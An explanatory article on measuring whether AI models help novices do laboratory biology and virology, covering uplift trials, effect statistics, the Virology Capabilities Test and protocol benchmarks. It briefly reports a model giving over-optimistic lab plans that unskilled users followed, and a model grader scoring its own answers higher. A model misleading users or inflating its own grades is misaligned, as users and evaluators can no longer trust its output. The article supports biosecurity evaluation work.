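# Do AI models help novices do virology and laboratory biology? Benchmarks, trials and how uplift is measured

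## What uplift means and how it is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer advanced questions about laboratory biology. Governments and AI developers want to know whether these models also enable untrained people to do laboratory work. AI safety researchers call this effect uplift, meaning how much better people perform with access to a model than similar people do without it. They worry that models could spread skills that few people have and that are useful both in medicine and in making biological weapons.

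In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties from a written test, the Virology Capabilities Test, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that summer in which 77 novices had access to the leading models of the day, including o3, and another 76 had only the internet. After eight weeks in a laboratory, however, 5.2% of the people with models had completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that chance easily explains.

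Both results can be right, because a model's test score and a novice's success in the laboratory are different quantities. Much of the disagreement about AI and biology comes from treating one as a measure of the other.

### The comparison group

A study of uplift needs at least two groups of people, one that works with a model and a control group that works without it. If the researchers assign people to the groups at random, the study is a randomized controlled trial, and they can attribute a difference in outcomes to the model rather than to, say, more motivated or better-educated participants.

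The control group in these studies normally has internet access. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting evaluations (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), quotes a definition from RAND, an American research institute, in which an uplift study measures a model's effect "relative to status quo tools (e.g. internet search)". To see why this matters, suppose that 5 in 100 novices would manage a task with no help, 20 in 100 with search engines, videos and scientific papers, and 30 in 100 with all of that plus a language model. If the control group had no help, the model would seem to add 25 successes per 100, but 15 of those would have been possible with the other resources alone, so the model adds only 10. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to misuse, focusing on the marginal advantage a determined user gains over open documents,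 search engines and ordinary software.

The choice of control group is still unsettled. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, and several stressed that a control is always relative to some existing technology. One interviewee gave the example of programmers, who already had autocomplete before AI coding assistants. Search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results, so researchers who want an internet-only control have to turn off or block the summaries, which leaves the control group with an internet that most people no longer use. This comparison still measures what language models as a whole add to everything else. A developer about to release a new model may instead want to know what it adds to the models already in circulation, which would require a control group with last year's models.

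People also use the word "uplift" in several ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects examples. RAND counts any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to mean help to people with bad intentions, and OpenAI has applied it to improvements from one model version to the next, with no human participants. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, define "capability uplift" as an ability of the AI systems. An uplift study may also find no uplift, and Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer because access to a model can leave performance unchanged or make it worse.

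### Some laboratory terms

A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle biological samples. Work done entirely on a computer, such as analysing a genetic sequence, is called *in silico*. A protocol is the written procedure for an experiment. Like a recipe, it assumes that the reader already has certain skills.

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that is hard to put into writing and that people usually pick up by doing or watching. Hong and colleagues give the examples of keeping a workspace sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A text-based model might be expected to convey such knowledge badly, which would leave novices stuck however good its written answers are. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) dispute this in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They point out that people stretch the term to cover any know-how an experiment needs, and they warn biosecurity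 professionals against relying on inexperience as a form of protection. Novices may also have struggled simply because the written answers were not so good. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their co-workers (2026) re-examined the transcripts of the 2025 trial and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice.

Much biological research is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate ends but could also be misused. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) contrasts biology with nuclear technology, where governments can control the fissile material; biological threats start from things that occur in nature, and the equipment is common. Viral reverse genetics, a dual-use technique for producing a virus from its known genetic sequence, recurs throughout the literature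 on uplift. Vaccine researchers depend on it, but somebody could also use it to obtain a dangerous virus without ever having a sample. Trials therefore use harmless stand-ins that call for similar skills.

### Four kinds of evidence

In a 2024 taxonomy, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, separated tests of models from controlled studies of what people can do with them. Participants' tasks differ considerably between those studies. The evidence can be grouped into four kinds by how close it is to real laboratory work.

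The least direct way to measure uplift is to have a model answer questions by itself. This kind of test, called a benchmark, is easy to repeat for each new model, and researchers can compare the scores across models. But it doesn't involve a user. Experts write the questions in their own vocabulary and include the relevant details. A novice may not know which details are relevant, think of the right follow-up question, or notice when an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues offer this as one reason why benchmarks could overstate a model's value to beginners. Benchmarks can also understate it, because most score a single reply, while a person can spend hours checking several models against one another.

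The next type of study tests how well people answer questions with a model's help. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours for the most involved problems, with or without language models. The results of such a study reflect how people use the model, including their hesitation and misplaced trust. They can also show whether the person contributes anything. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend scoring the model alone on the same tasks, because otherwise nobody can tell collaboration from copying the model's answers. But participants are still given a defined problem with a correct answer, and they do no laboratory work.

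Writing a plan is a more open task than answering a set of questions, because participants must decide for themselves what the steps are and what to look up. They describe how they would carry out a long project, and experts score the plan for accuracy and completeness. Language models write fluent, well-organised text, and graders may reward that fluency, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the participant is better at planning. Writing a plan also doesn't test whether a novice can work out what went wrong when an experiment fails.

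In the most direct kind of study, people do the experiment themselves. Instruments can then measure whether it worked, and assessors don't need to know who had a model. Romero-Severson and colleagues reserve the phrase "real uplift" for this kind of practical improvement, as opposed to uplift in knowledge. But Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial did not test whether a novice could set one up or obtain the materials. The tasks were also separate, and nobody had to combine them into a whole project. A trial also has to pick one route through a problem, and an interviewee of Paskov and colleagues cautioned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. Laboratory trials are also slow. By METR's count, developers launched four new frontier models while the 2025 trial was running.

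A more realistic study is a better test of uplift, but its result can be less precise. A benchmark can use hundreds of questions and repeat them many times, while the central result of the 2025 trial is based on nine people who finished, four with models and five without.

Also, none of the four kinds measures danger. According to the founding document of the *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), run by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, an analyst needs more than a test result to estimate a change in risk. The analyst has to specify the actor and the path to harm, then show that the capability removes or weakens a bottleneck on that path, or makes the harm worse. A higher score on a knowledge test may mean little if the actor lacks hands-on skill or access to materials.

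### Measuring the size of an effect

Suppose 100 novices attempt a task with a model and 30 succeed, while 100 others attempt it with the internet alone and 20 succeed. There are three common ways to express the difference. Their names come from medicine, where the outcome was usually bad, so "risk" here means the share of people who succeed.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 30% − 20% | 10 percentage points |
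| Risk ratio | 30% ÷ 20% | 1.5 |
| Odds ratio | (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) | about 1.71 |

The risk difference is the number of extra successes per hundred people. The risk ratio is one group's success rate divided by the other's, so 1 means no effect and 1.5 means success was 50% more common. The odds ratio does the same with odds, which are successes divided by failures. If 30 of 100 people succeed in one group and 20 of 100 in the other, the odds are 30 to 70 and 20 to 80. Few people think in odds, but papers often report odds ratios because the standard statistical models for yes-or-no outcomes produce them.

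The odds ratio is always farther from 1 than the risk ratio, unless there is no effect. The two are close when success is rare but can differ widely when it is common. With success rates of 80% and 60%, for example, the risk ratio is 1.33 and the odds ratio is 2.67. Reading an odds ratio as "times more likely" therefore overstates the effect. Zhang and colleagues write that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than the control group. They also report that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is still a large effect but a factor of roughly 3.4. The confidence interval they give for the 4.16 is for an odds ratio, which accounts for most of the discrepancy.

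Ratios hide the starting point. Going from 2 successes in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 is a risk ratio of 1.5, but a difference of only a tenth of a percentage point. Vaccaro and colleagues nonetheless propose a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it, as the main measure of harmful uplift, because it has no units and so can be compared across different kinds of task. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, which they would treat as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked. In a small study that conclusion could be wrong, because even if none of 20 people succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 14%.

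Ratios have no units, which also makes it tempting to compare numbers that aren't comparable. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, has a table of past studies that lists the 4.16 in the same column as 2.53 for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. The 2.53 is an ordinary ratio from a trial with a different task. Chan and colleagues advise against directly comparing uplift estimates across written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work, which seems sound even when the studies use the same kind of ratio.

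### Allowing for chance

If other people had signed up for the invented study, the counts might have been 27 and 23, or 34 and 18. Several statistical methods account for this variation.

A P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model made no difference. For 30 out of 100 in one group against 20 out of 100 in the other, a standard test gives a P value of about 0.10, or one in ten. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the P value is below 0.05, so this one is not significant. People often mistake the P value for the probability that the model has no effect.

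A confidence interval gives a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. More exactly, a 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true value 95% of the time if the study were repeated many times. In the example, the interval runs from about −2 to +22 percentage points, so the data are equally compatible with a model that slightly lowers the success rate and one that doubles it.

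A credible interval belongs to Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts from an explicit assumption about which effects are plausible and updates it with the data. It permits the statement that most readers want to make anyway: given the assumptions and the data, the true value lies in this range with 95% probability. Hong and colleagues report both sorts. For the central sequence of tasks, the observed risk ratio was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. In a later analysis, which they devised after seeing how few people finished, they pooled all the tasks and estimated a risk ratio of about 1.4 for a typical one, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of 85.5% that the effect was positive. (The matching upper ends are a coincidence.)

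A non-significant result therefore does not show that there is no effect. If the invented study had 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 6 and 14 points and the P value would drop below one in a million, even though the model would be exactly as helpful as before. The smaller study lacked statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers report effect sizes with their intervals and replace the labels "significant" and "non-significant" with grades of evidence. It also recommends a stricter P value threshold of 0.005 for claiming a new effect.

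A stricter threshold guards against false alarms, which is the usual priority in science. Vaccaro and colleagues think safety research should reverse that priority, because overlooking a dangerous effect does more harm than a false alarm. They think anyone who claims that a model is harmless should have to pass an equivalence test, which means naming the largest tolerable effect in advance and then showing that the data rule out anything larger. The 2025 trial would not have passed with a limit of a 50% increase in novices' success, because its confidence interval reached up to 2.62 and so could not rule out a larger effect.

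## The Virology Capabilities Test

The finding that o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published it in April 2025. Researchers from MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC also took part, according to TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. Many earlier biology benchmarks tested factual recall, much like exams. SecureBio and its partners wanted to measure how well models help with troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed and what to try next.

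### Writing and filtering the questions

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the team that built the test recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, many of them at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. They averaged just under six years of experience. SecureBio writes that 68 experts contributed questions, while AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, lists 57 virologists as co-developers. The numbers may differ because some people's questions did not make it into the final set.

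The contributors submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, with writers and reviewers anonymous to each other. The team also removed any question that non-experts could answer correctly using web search. Of the 322 questions that remained, 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

SecureBio calls the surviving questions "Google-proof". The filter suits a test of uplift because it selects problems where the internet alone is little help to an outsider and a model could add something. But it also makes the questions harder than a virologist's ordinary work, which includes many problems that a search can solve. A VCT score therefore doesn't estimate how often a virologist or a model would be right in routine work.

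A typical question describes an experiment, often with a picture of the result, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Topics include virus isolation, genetic manipulation and tissue culture. SecureBio divides the knowledge the questions require into fundamental, visual and tacit. Interpreting an ambiguous image requires visual knowledge. SecureBio describes tacit knowledge as the kind that resides "not in textbooks but in lab meetings and hallway conversations".

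This is a narrower sense of "tacit" than the one in most arguments about laboratory skill. It covers know-how that may be missing from textbooks but that a virologist can write down as a statement, and whose truth colleagues can agree on. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, distinguish such knowledge from somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill that people acquire by doing. They note that multiple-choice tests generally don't capture this skill, but they doubt that it is the main obstacle, since virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic virology treat it as one difficulty among several.

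The team chose methods with dual-use potential and closely related ones. It left out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small part of virology that it judged too hazardous. The remaining methods are standard ones that researchers use every day for beneficial work, and SecureBio states that the VCT does not measure hazardousness as such.

### Scoring

The VCT has three formats. Test-takers either pick the single correct option, select all the correct statements from a list, or write a free answer that a grader marks against a rubric. SecureBio recommends the second format, called multiple-response, and used it to test the human experts.

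Each multiple-response question comes with four to ten statements. The answerer gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from a company that tested its own model on the VCT, puts the rule in a formula:

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

Here N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the answerer selected. The term in square brackets is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise, so there is no partial credit.

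Guessing rarely succeeds under this rule. Each statement can be selected or not, so k statements allow 2ᵏ selections, and only one of them is right.

| Statements or options | Possible selections | Chance of guessing the exact set | Chance of guessing a single correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 6.3% | 25% |
| 7 | 128 | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 10% |

On an ordinary test with four options, a score of 22% would be worse than chance. On the VCT it is far above chance.

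The rule also magnifies small differences in knowledge. If errors are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time would get 66% of the questions with four statements right (0.9⁴) but only 35% of those with ten (0.9¹⁰). On the same assumption, if every question had seven statements, the experts' average of 22.1% would correspond to judging about 81% of statements correctly, and o3's 43.8% to about 89%. These figures are rough because real errors aren't independent. Someone who misreads the experiment will get several statements wrong together. Still, a model can double the experts' score with a fairly modest advantage on each statement. A practical reason for such strict scoring is that one piece of bad advice can spoil an otherwise sound experiment.

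Ho and Berg compared the published results for the three formats and found that models scored lower on the recommended format, which presents a list of statements, than when they had to pick a single option or write the answer themselves. The comparison with written answers is loose because they are marked differently, but it gives no sign that the list of statements inflates the models' scores by giving the answer away.

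### The expert baseline

To measure human performance, the team asked virologists to declare their areas of expertise and gave each of them questions from those areas. According to AI Frontiers, the experts had not written or reviewed the questions they received. Zhang and colleagues, who worked with several SecureBio researchers, report that experts taking the VCT and similar benchmarks had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The experts were therefore comparable to an internet-only control group, but with years of training.

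They averaged 22.1%, and o3 scored 43.8%. These two figures cover different questions, because o3 answered the whole test while each virologist answered only a tailored part of it. The claim about 94% of experts comes from a fairer comparison, in which the model and the person answer the same questions. Suppose a virologist answered 20 questions and got five right. If the model got nine of those 20 right, it outperformed that virologist. SecureBio compared o3 with the experts on their matched sets in this way and found that it was ahead of 94% of them. (AI Frontiers puts o3 in the 95th percentile.)

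The 94% is thus a rank among people rather than a share of correct answers, and o3 got more than half of the questions wrong. A rank also doesn't show how far o3 outscored the experts, and it can be unreliable if the experts answered few questions each. On a related SecureBio benchmark, one expert had answered only two. SecureBio's recruits were working researchers with an average of just under six years of experience, so outscoring nearly all of them does not place a model above the leading figures in the field.

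The ban on consulting colleagues makes sense for measuring individuals, but it excludes the way laboratories usually solve such problems. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account recalls taking pictures and notebook pages to several colleagues during a PhD, each of whom had spent two to twenty years on variations of one technique. A model that outperforms a virologist working alone for half an hour may therefore not outperform a laboratory. But a model that gave comparable advice would make a bigger difference to someone outside the profession, who has no such colleagues.

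SecureBio afterwards asked some of the virologists whether a model that matched their performance on VCT-like problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, though none of those asked was using language models at work.

### Scores since 2025

Models could outscore expert virologists well before the test was published. According to SecureBio, the first to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, when models that reason at length before answering had not yet arrived. By the time the test came out, all but one of the leading models the team tried scored above the expert average, according to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*.

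o3's score has since been overtaken too. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and outperformed every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had been the first model to do so. Two months later Anthropic published scores of 56% for Claude Mythos 5 and 57% for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards.

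| Model | Reported by | Score | Share of experts outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists (average) | SecureBio, 2025 | 22.1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | SecureBio, 2025 | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SecureBio, 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | SecureBio, 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | SecureBio, April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic, June 2026 | 50% | not given |
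| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, June 2026 | 47% | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, June 2026 | 57% | not given |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, June 2026 | 56% | not given |

Differences of one or two points in this table mean little. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% plus or minus 0.3 points, from at least ten runs, but a margin that narrow can only reflect variation between runs. Replacing the test's 322 questions with similar ones could move a score near 50% by up to about five points in either direction. Models that answer the same questions can be compared more precisely, but not to within a single point.

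The score also depends on how the tester runs the model. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so refusals can make a model's knowledge of virology look weaker than it is. SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 with the filter for biological content switched off and saw no refusals on the VCT. For Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier version without the usual safeguards, because refusals would otherwise have lowered them. Such scores estimate a model's knowledge, and members of the public may get less help from the released version. Formatting can also affect scores. Reflection AI found that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, which made the scoring software treat clear answers as missing, so Reflection AI removed the sign before marking.

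A revised version of the test, VCT-V2, appeared in July 2026 with 279 questions, 107 of them without images. Reflection AI used those 107 to compare 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2 scored highest at 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T at 55.5%. Reflection's own model, Beam, tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52%. Experts had scored 21.1% on the same questions. These results don't belong in the table above because the questions are different and none has an image. They do show that scores of more than twice the expert average are no longer limited to models that a company runs on its own servers, where it can monitor users and block requests.

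### From a score to a danger

In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott regard a high score on the test as a "reasonable proxy" for useful ability in virology, whether the user is malicious or legitimate, because the questions are practical and specific. They compare the few hundred virologists from top programmes with the hundreds of millions of people who use language models, and argue that if the models give all these users the skills, the probability of a deliberate release rises by orders of magnitude.

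Ho and Berg think a model that does badly on a benchmark probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. They consider the VCT more informative than other common biology benchmarks because it is difficult and aims to test unwritten practical knowledge. They say that models outscoring experts on it gives some credibility to the worry that they are dangerous, but they remain sceptical of inferring uplift from such tests.

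The experts averaged 22.1% on the VCT, yet they run successful experiments for a living, so a high score can't be necessary for competent laboratory work, and it may not be sufficient either. The average is low partly because the marking is strict and partly because the test excludes questions that a search could answer. Specialisation probably contributes too, since two virologists who declare the same area of expertise may have used different versions of a technique.

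Another possible explanation is that some of the official answers are debatable. Ho and Berg suggest that the problems are so specialised that they approach the limits of expert agreement. SecureBio says that each answer represents the consensus of a few virologists, and that individual experts were worse at identifying this consensus than the team had expected. It also noticed a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the answer key. The team thinks models have absorbed the experience of many specialists from papers, forums and patents, and so reproduce a kind of "wisdom of the crowd". That seems plausible, but the consensus could be wrong. Peer review, rather than a repeat of each experiment, determined which answers count as correct, so a model would lose the point if it were right and the key wrong.

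As in other benchmarks, an expert frames each problem before the model sees it. SecureBio accepts "to some degree" that asking such detailed questions takes expertise. It replies that tutorials, manuals and the AI models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems where virologists think a person is then most likely to fail without experienced guidance. A test that only models take can't confirm this prediction about beginners. Zhang and colleagues later gave VCT questions to novices with and without language models, but those novices still started from the expert's description of the problem.

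The model also has only one turn to answer, whereas a real user could continue the conversation. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* treats benchmark scores as usually a lower limit on capability, since web search, additional training and better prompts can all raise them. It adds that scores may be too high if questions have leaked, because a model that was trained on the answers can repeat them without understanding.

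A conversation can also go wrong, depending on the user. When Anthropic had people test Claude Mythos 5.1 on biological and chemical problems, the model tended to offer optimistic plans and revise them when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of the errors, while those who didn't know how carried the errors forward. The VCT doesn't measure whether a user would catch a model's mistakes or follow them.

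### How much room is left

A benchmark is saturated when models all score about equally well on it, so it is no longer useful for comparing them. Ho and Berg report that Anthropic described the VCT as saturated in 2025 because its model had passed the expert average. They thought this was probably a mistake, because the best score at the time was o3's 43.8%, and a higher score would have been impossible only if an implausible number of questions were faulty. Models scored above 50% a year later, which confirmed that the test had not been saturated.

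The test can now show little further progress relative to people, however, because a model that has outscored every expert cannot rank any higher. Anthropic still counts a score as notable if it reaches the expert average of 22.1%. That threshold separated strong models from weak ones in early 2024, but all the models in the table have passed it. The raw scores leave more room for improvement, since even Mythos Preview missed 43% of the questions. Nobody knows how many of those misses reflect missing knowledge and how many reflect disagreement with the answer key, so the highest score a perfect virologist could reach is also unknown.

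VCT scores have also begun to diverge from other assessments. Deloitte reviewers judged Mythos 5 more capable overall than Mythos Preview in their biology exercises, yet Mythos 5 scored a point lower on the VCT. Opus 4.8 scored three points lower than Opus 4.7. Differences this small could be noise, but even then the test did not detect the improvement the reviewers saw.

SecureBio defends benchmarks partly because they cost less than laboratory trials. It estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and running it on a new model costs a fraction of that, whereas a trial large enough to give a clear answer costs millions. It expects any benchmark to last only a few generations of models, but researchers can keep a continuous record of progress if the old test and its successor overlap for a while.

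The other part of the defence is that benchmarks can rule out a danger. If a model does badly even with good prompts and tools, it probably lacks the knowledge to be much help. Ho and Berg describe the same asymmetry, and ruling out danger in this way is the most dependable use of the VCT. The test can still clear a small or weak model if the tester has made a serious effort to get the best out of it. But the strongest models no longer do badly, so for them the test can't rule out the danger that worried its developers.

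To learn more from a high score, researchers would have to connect it with results from real laboratories, such as those of Hong and colleagues. SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift". The idea comes from vaccine research, where an easily measured immune response can serve as a proxy for protection against disease. Researchers would search the transcripts of a laboratory trial for points where a model helped or misled a participant, then check whether a benchmark question on the same method separates good models from bad ones. If it does, the question could substitute for part of the next trial. SecureBio acknowledges that the relation between benchmark scores and potential harm is still poorly understood.

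## Benchmarks of protocols and everyday laboratory work

A VCT question usually concerns one problem at one moment, but laboratory work consists of procedures in which a choice at one step limits what is possible afterwards. If a scientist starts with a larger sample, a container may be too small or a waiting time too short several steps later. Someone who can define every term in a protocol could still miss this. Benchmark developers therefore test whether a model understands a procedure by giving it tasks such as finding a planted mistake, adapting the protocol to a new purpose, interpreting the results or deciding what to do next.

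### Planted mistakes

Two early tests of this kind appeared in 2024. LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, covered many parts of biological research, from searching the literature to handling genetic sequences. In its protocol section, ProtocolQA, models answered multiple-choice questions about a protocol that contained an error. In Igor Ivanov's BioLP-bench, each protocol contained a critical mistake, and the model had to identify the step responsible. *BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) is a larger collection of protocol tasks, including correcting errors and writing protocols.

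OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading model of late 2024, roughly matched human experts on both tests. It scored 81% on ProtocolQA, where the experts scored 79%, and 36% on BioLP-bench, where they scored 38%. The two expert baselines aren't equivalent, since PhD-level scientists took ProtocolQA and graduate students took BioLP-bench. However, models with similar scores on ProtocolQA could differ by a factor of two on BioLP-bench, and nobody has established why.

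The multiple-choice format may be part of the reason. With four options, a model that knows the answer to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest will score 70% on average, and one that can rule out some options will score higher. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a harder replacement for LAB-Bench, dropped multiple choice. By then, models had come close to the maximum score or overtaken people on several parts of the original.

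LABBench2 has more than 1,900 tasks, 125 of them about protocols. For each of these, a biologist took a protocol from a public collection or their own work and introduced an error that would unambiguously spoil the result. The biologist then described the spoiled result and asked which error caused it. Models tend to suggest several changes at once, so the instructions limit them to one. The protocols are longer than in the earlier version, and in some cases the model has to find the error in a PDF of the whole document.

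Across all kinds of task, models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench. Guessing among four options adds at most 25 points, so it can't explain the whole drop. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to LABBench2's written answers and more realistic settings, in which a model often has to find the relevant information before using it.

Developers still assess risk with tests built on planted mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) lists TroubleshootingBench, a set of laboratory errors devised by experts, and a version of ProtocolQA with written answers among its biological and chemical evaluations.

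The design is limited, however, because the model is told that the protocol contains a mistake, and the question writer has made sure that this mistake explains the result. In a real laboratory, a failed experiment may have several causes, or the protocol may be correct but carried out badly. Novices' mistakes are often of this last kind, and even a careful reading of the protocol can't reveal them.

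### Changes that scientists made

Scientists usually adapt a published protocol to their own samples, equipment and aims. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from such adaptations in *BenchBench-Protocol*. They work for Benchling, whose software scientists use to plan and record experiments, and they compared published protocols with the versions that scientists had modified in it.

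The team turned each difference between the two versions into a question that a scientist might ask a chatbot. They based the marking scheme on the change the scientist had actually made and its consequences for later steps. At least two reviewers with a PhD in a relevant field and at least three years of experience as a scientist then rated each task. The team kept only tasks that scored in the top two grades for relevance, scientific soundness, accuracy of the marking scheme and overall quality. This left 149 tasks from 96 published protocols in nine areas of laboratory biology, mostly protein work, cell culture, cloning and imaging.

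Sivakumar and colleagues built a broader test than the word "modification" suggests. They labelled each of the 149 tasks by the skill that carried most of the marks. That skill was checking a plan for gaps in 38 tasks, interpreting a result in 35, troubleshooting in 29, deciding what to record in 23 and adapting a procedure in only 14.

### How a rubric turns an answer into a score

The answers are free text, so a grader marks them against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. In BenchBench-Protocol, each item earns 0, 1 (partial credit) or 2 points and is weighted by importance.

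An example from the kitchen shows how this works. Suppose someone has a recipe for a loaf of bread and wants to make twelve rolls from the same dough, then freeze half of them. A chatbot's answer might earn these marks:

| Criterion | Weight | Mark (0–2) | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortens the baking time | 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Lets the rolls cool before freezing | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Leaves enough space between the rolls | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
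| Keeps the dough itself unchanged | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | | 12 | 20 |

If wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and sᵢ is its mark, the score is

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ 2wᵢ = 12/20 = 60%

Now suppose a second answer gets full marks for cooling, spacing and dough but leaves the baking time as it was. It also earns 12 of the 20 points, yet anyone who followed it would burn all twelve rolls. The weights reduce this problem but can't remove it, because the score is a sum and a laboratory procedure can fail at a single step. A rubric score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the answers would work. Nor is it comparable with a VCT score, since all-or-nothing marking would give both of these answers zero. (Some trials use rubrics to mark plans that people write, and the same caution applies to them.)

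### Results on BenchBench-Protocol

Sivakumar and colleagues tested nine models with internet access, at their highest reasoning settings, and had each of them attempt every task ten times.

| Model | Average score | Best of ten attempts | Refused or unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | 75.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7% | 62.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 57.7% | 0% |
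| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3% | 52.7% | 0% |
| Inkling | 39.4% | 54.1% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9% | 53.3% | 0.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9% | 54.9% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1% | 47.6% | 7.1% |

Claude Opus 5 has a clear lead, with a 95% confidence interval from 56.8% to 61.5%. Lower in the table, the ranking depends partly on formatting, because refusals and unreadable answers count as zero. GLM 5.2 averaged about 42% on the answers the grader could read, which would put it above three of the models now ranked ahead of it.

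The third column shows the score if somebody picks the best of ten answers to each task. Kimi K3 gains much more from this than GPT-5.6 Sol, because its answers vary more. But reaching this score requires a user who always recognises the best answer. An experienced scientist might come close to that, while a novice who chose at random would get only the average score.

Models did better when they had to reason from evidence to a conclusion than when they had to judge which explanation was most likely or which approach an expert would prefer. Sivakumar and colleagues connect the weaker performance with tacit knowledge, but this view is tentative because they based it on an informal reading of the failures.

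The grader was GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the nine language models under test. To check its marks, the team had Claude Opus 5 grade 20 of the tasks again. The two graders gave identical marks 81.2% of the time and almost never differed by more than one level. But Claude gave higher marks, by 5.7 percentage points on average and by 10.6 points for its own answers, which rose from 55.0% to 65.6%. Sivakumar and colleagues report no significant difference between the graders, but in their own figures the confidence interval for the shift excludes zero for every model. Claude Opus 5 came first with either grader, but its score is less certain than the narrow interval around 59.2% suggests, because that interval doesn't account for the choice of grader.

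### Raw images and readings

Scientists spend much of their day interpreting results. Earlier benchmarks tested this with figures from scientific papers, and models have become good at reading those. Laurent and colleagues found that leading models could interpret figures, and especially tables, when given them directly. Scores fell when the models got the whole paper and had to locate the figure, and fell further when they also had to find the paper.

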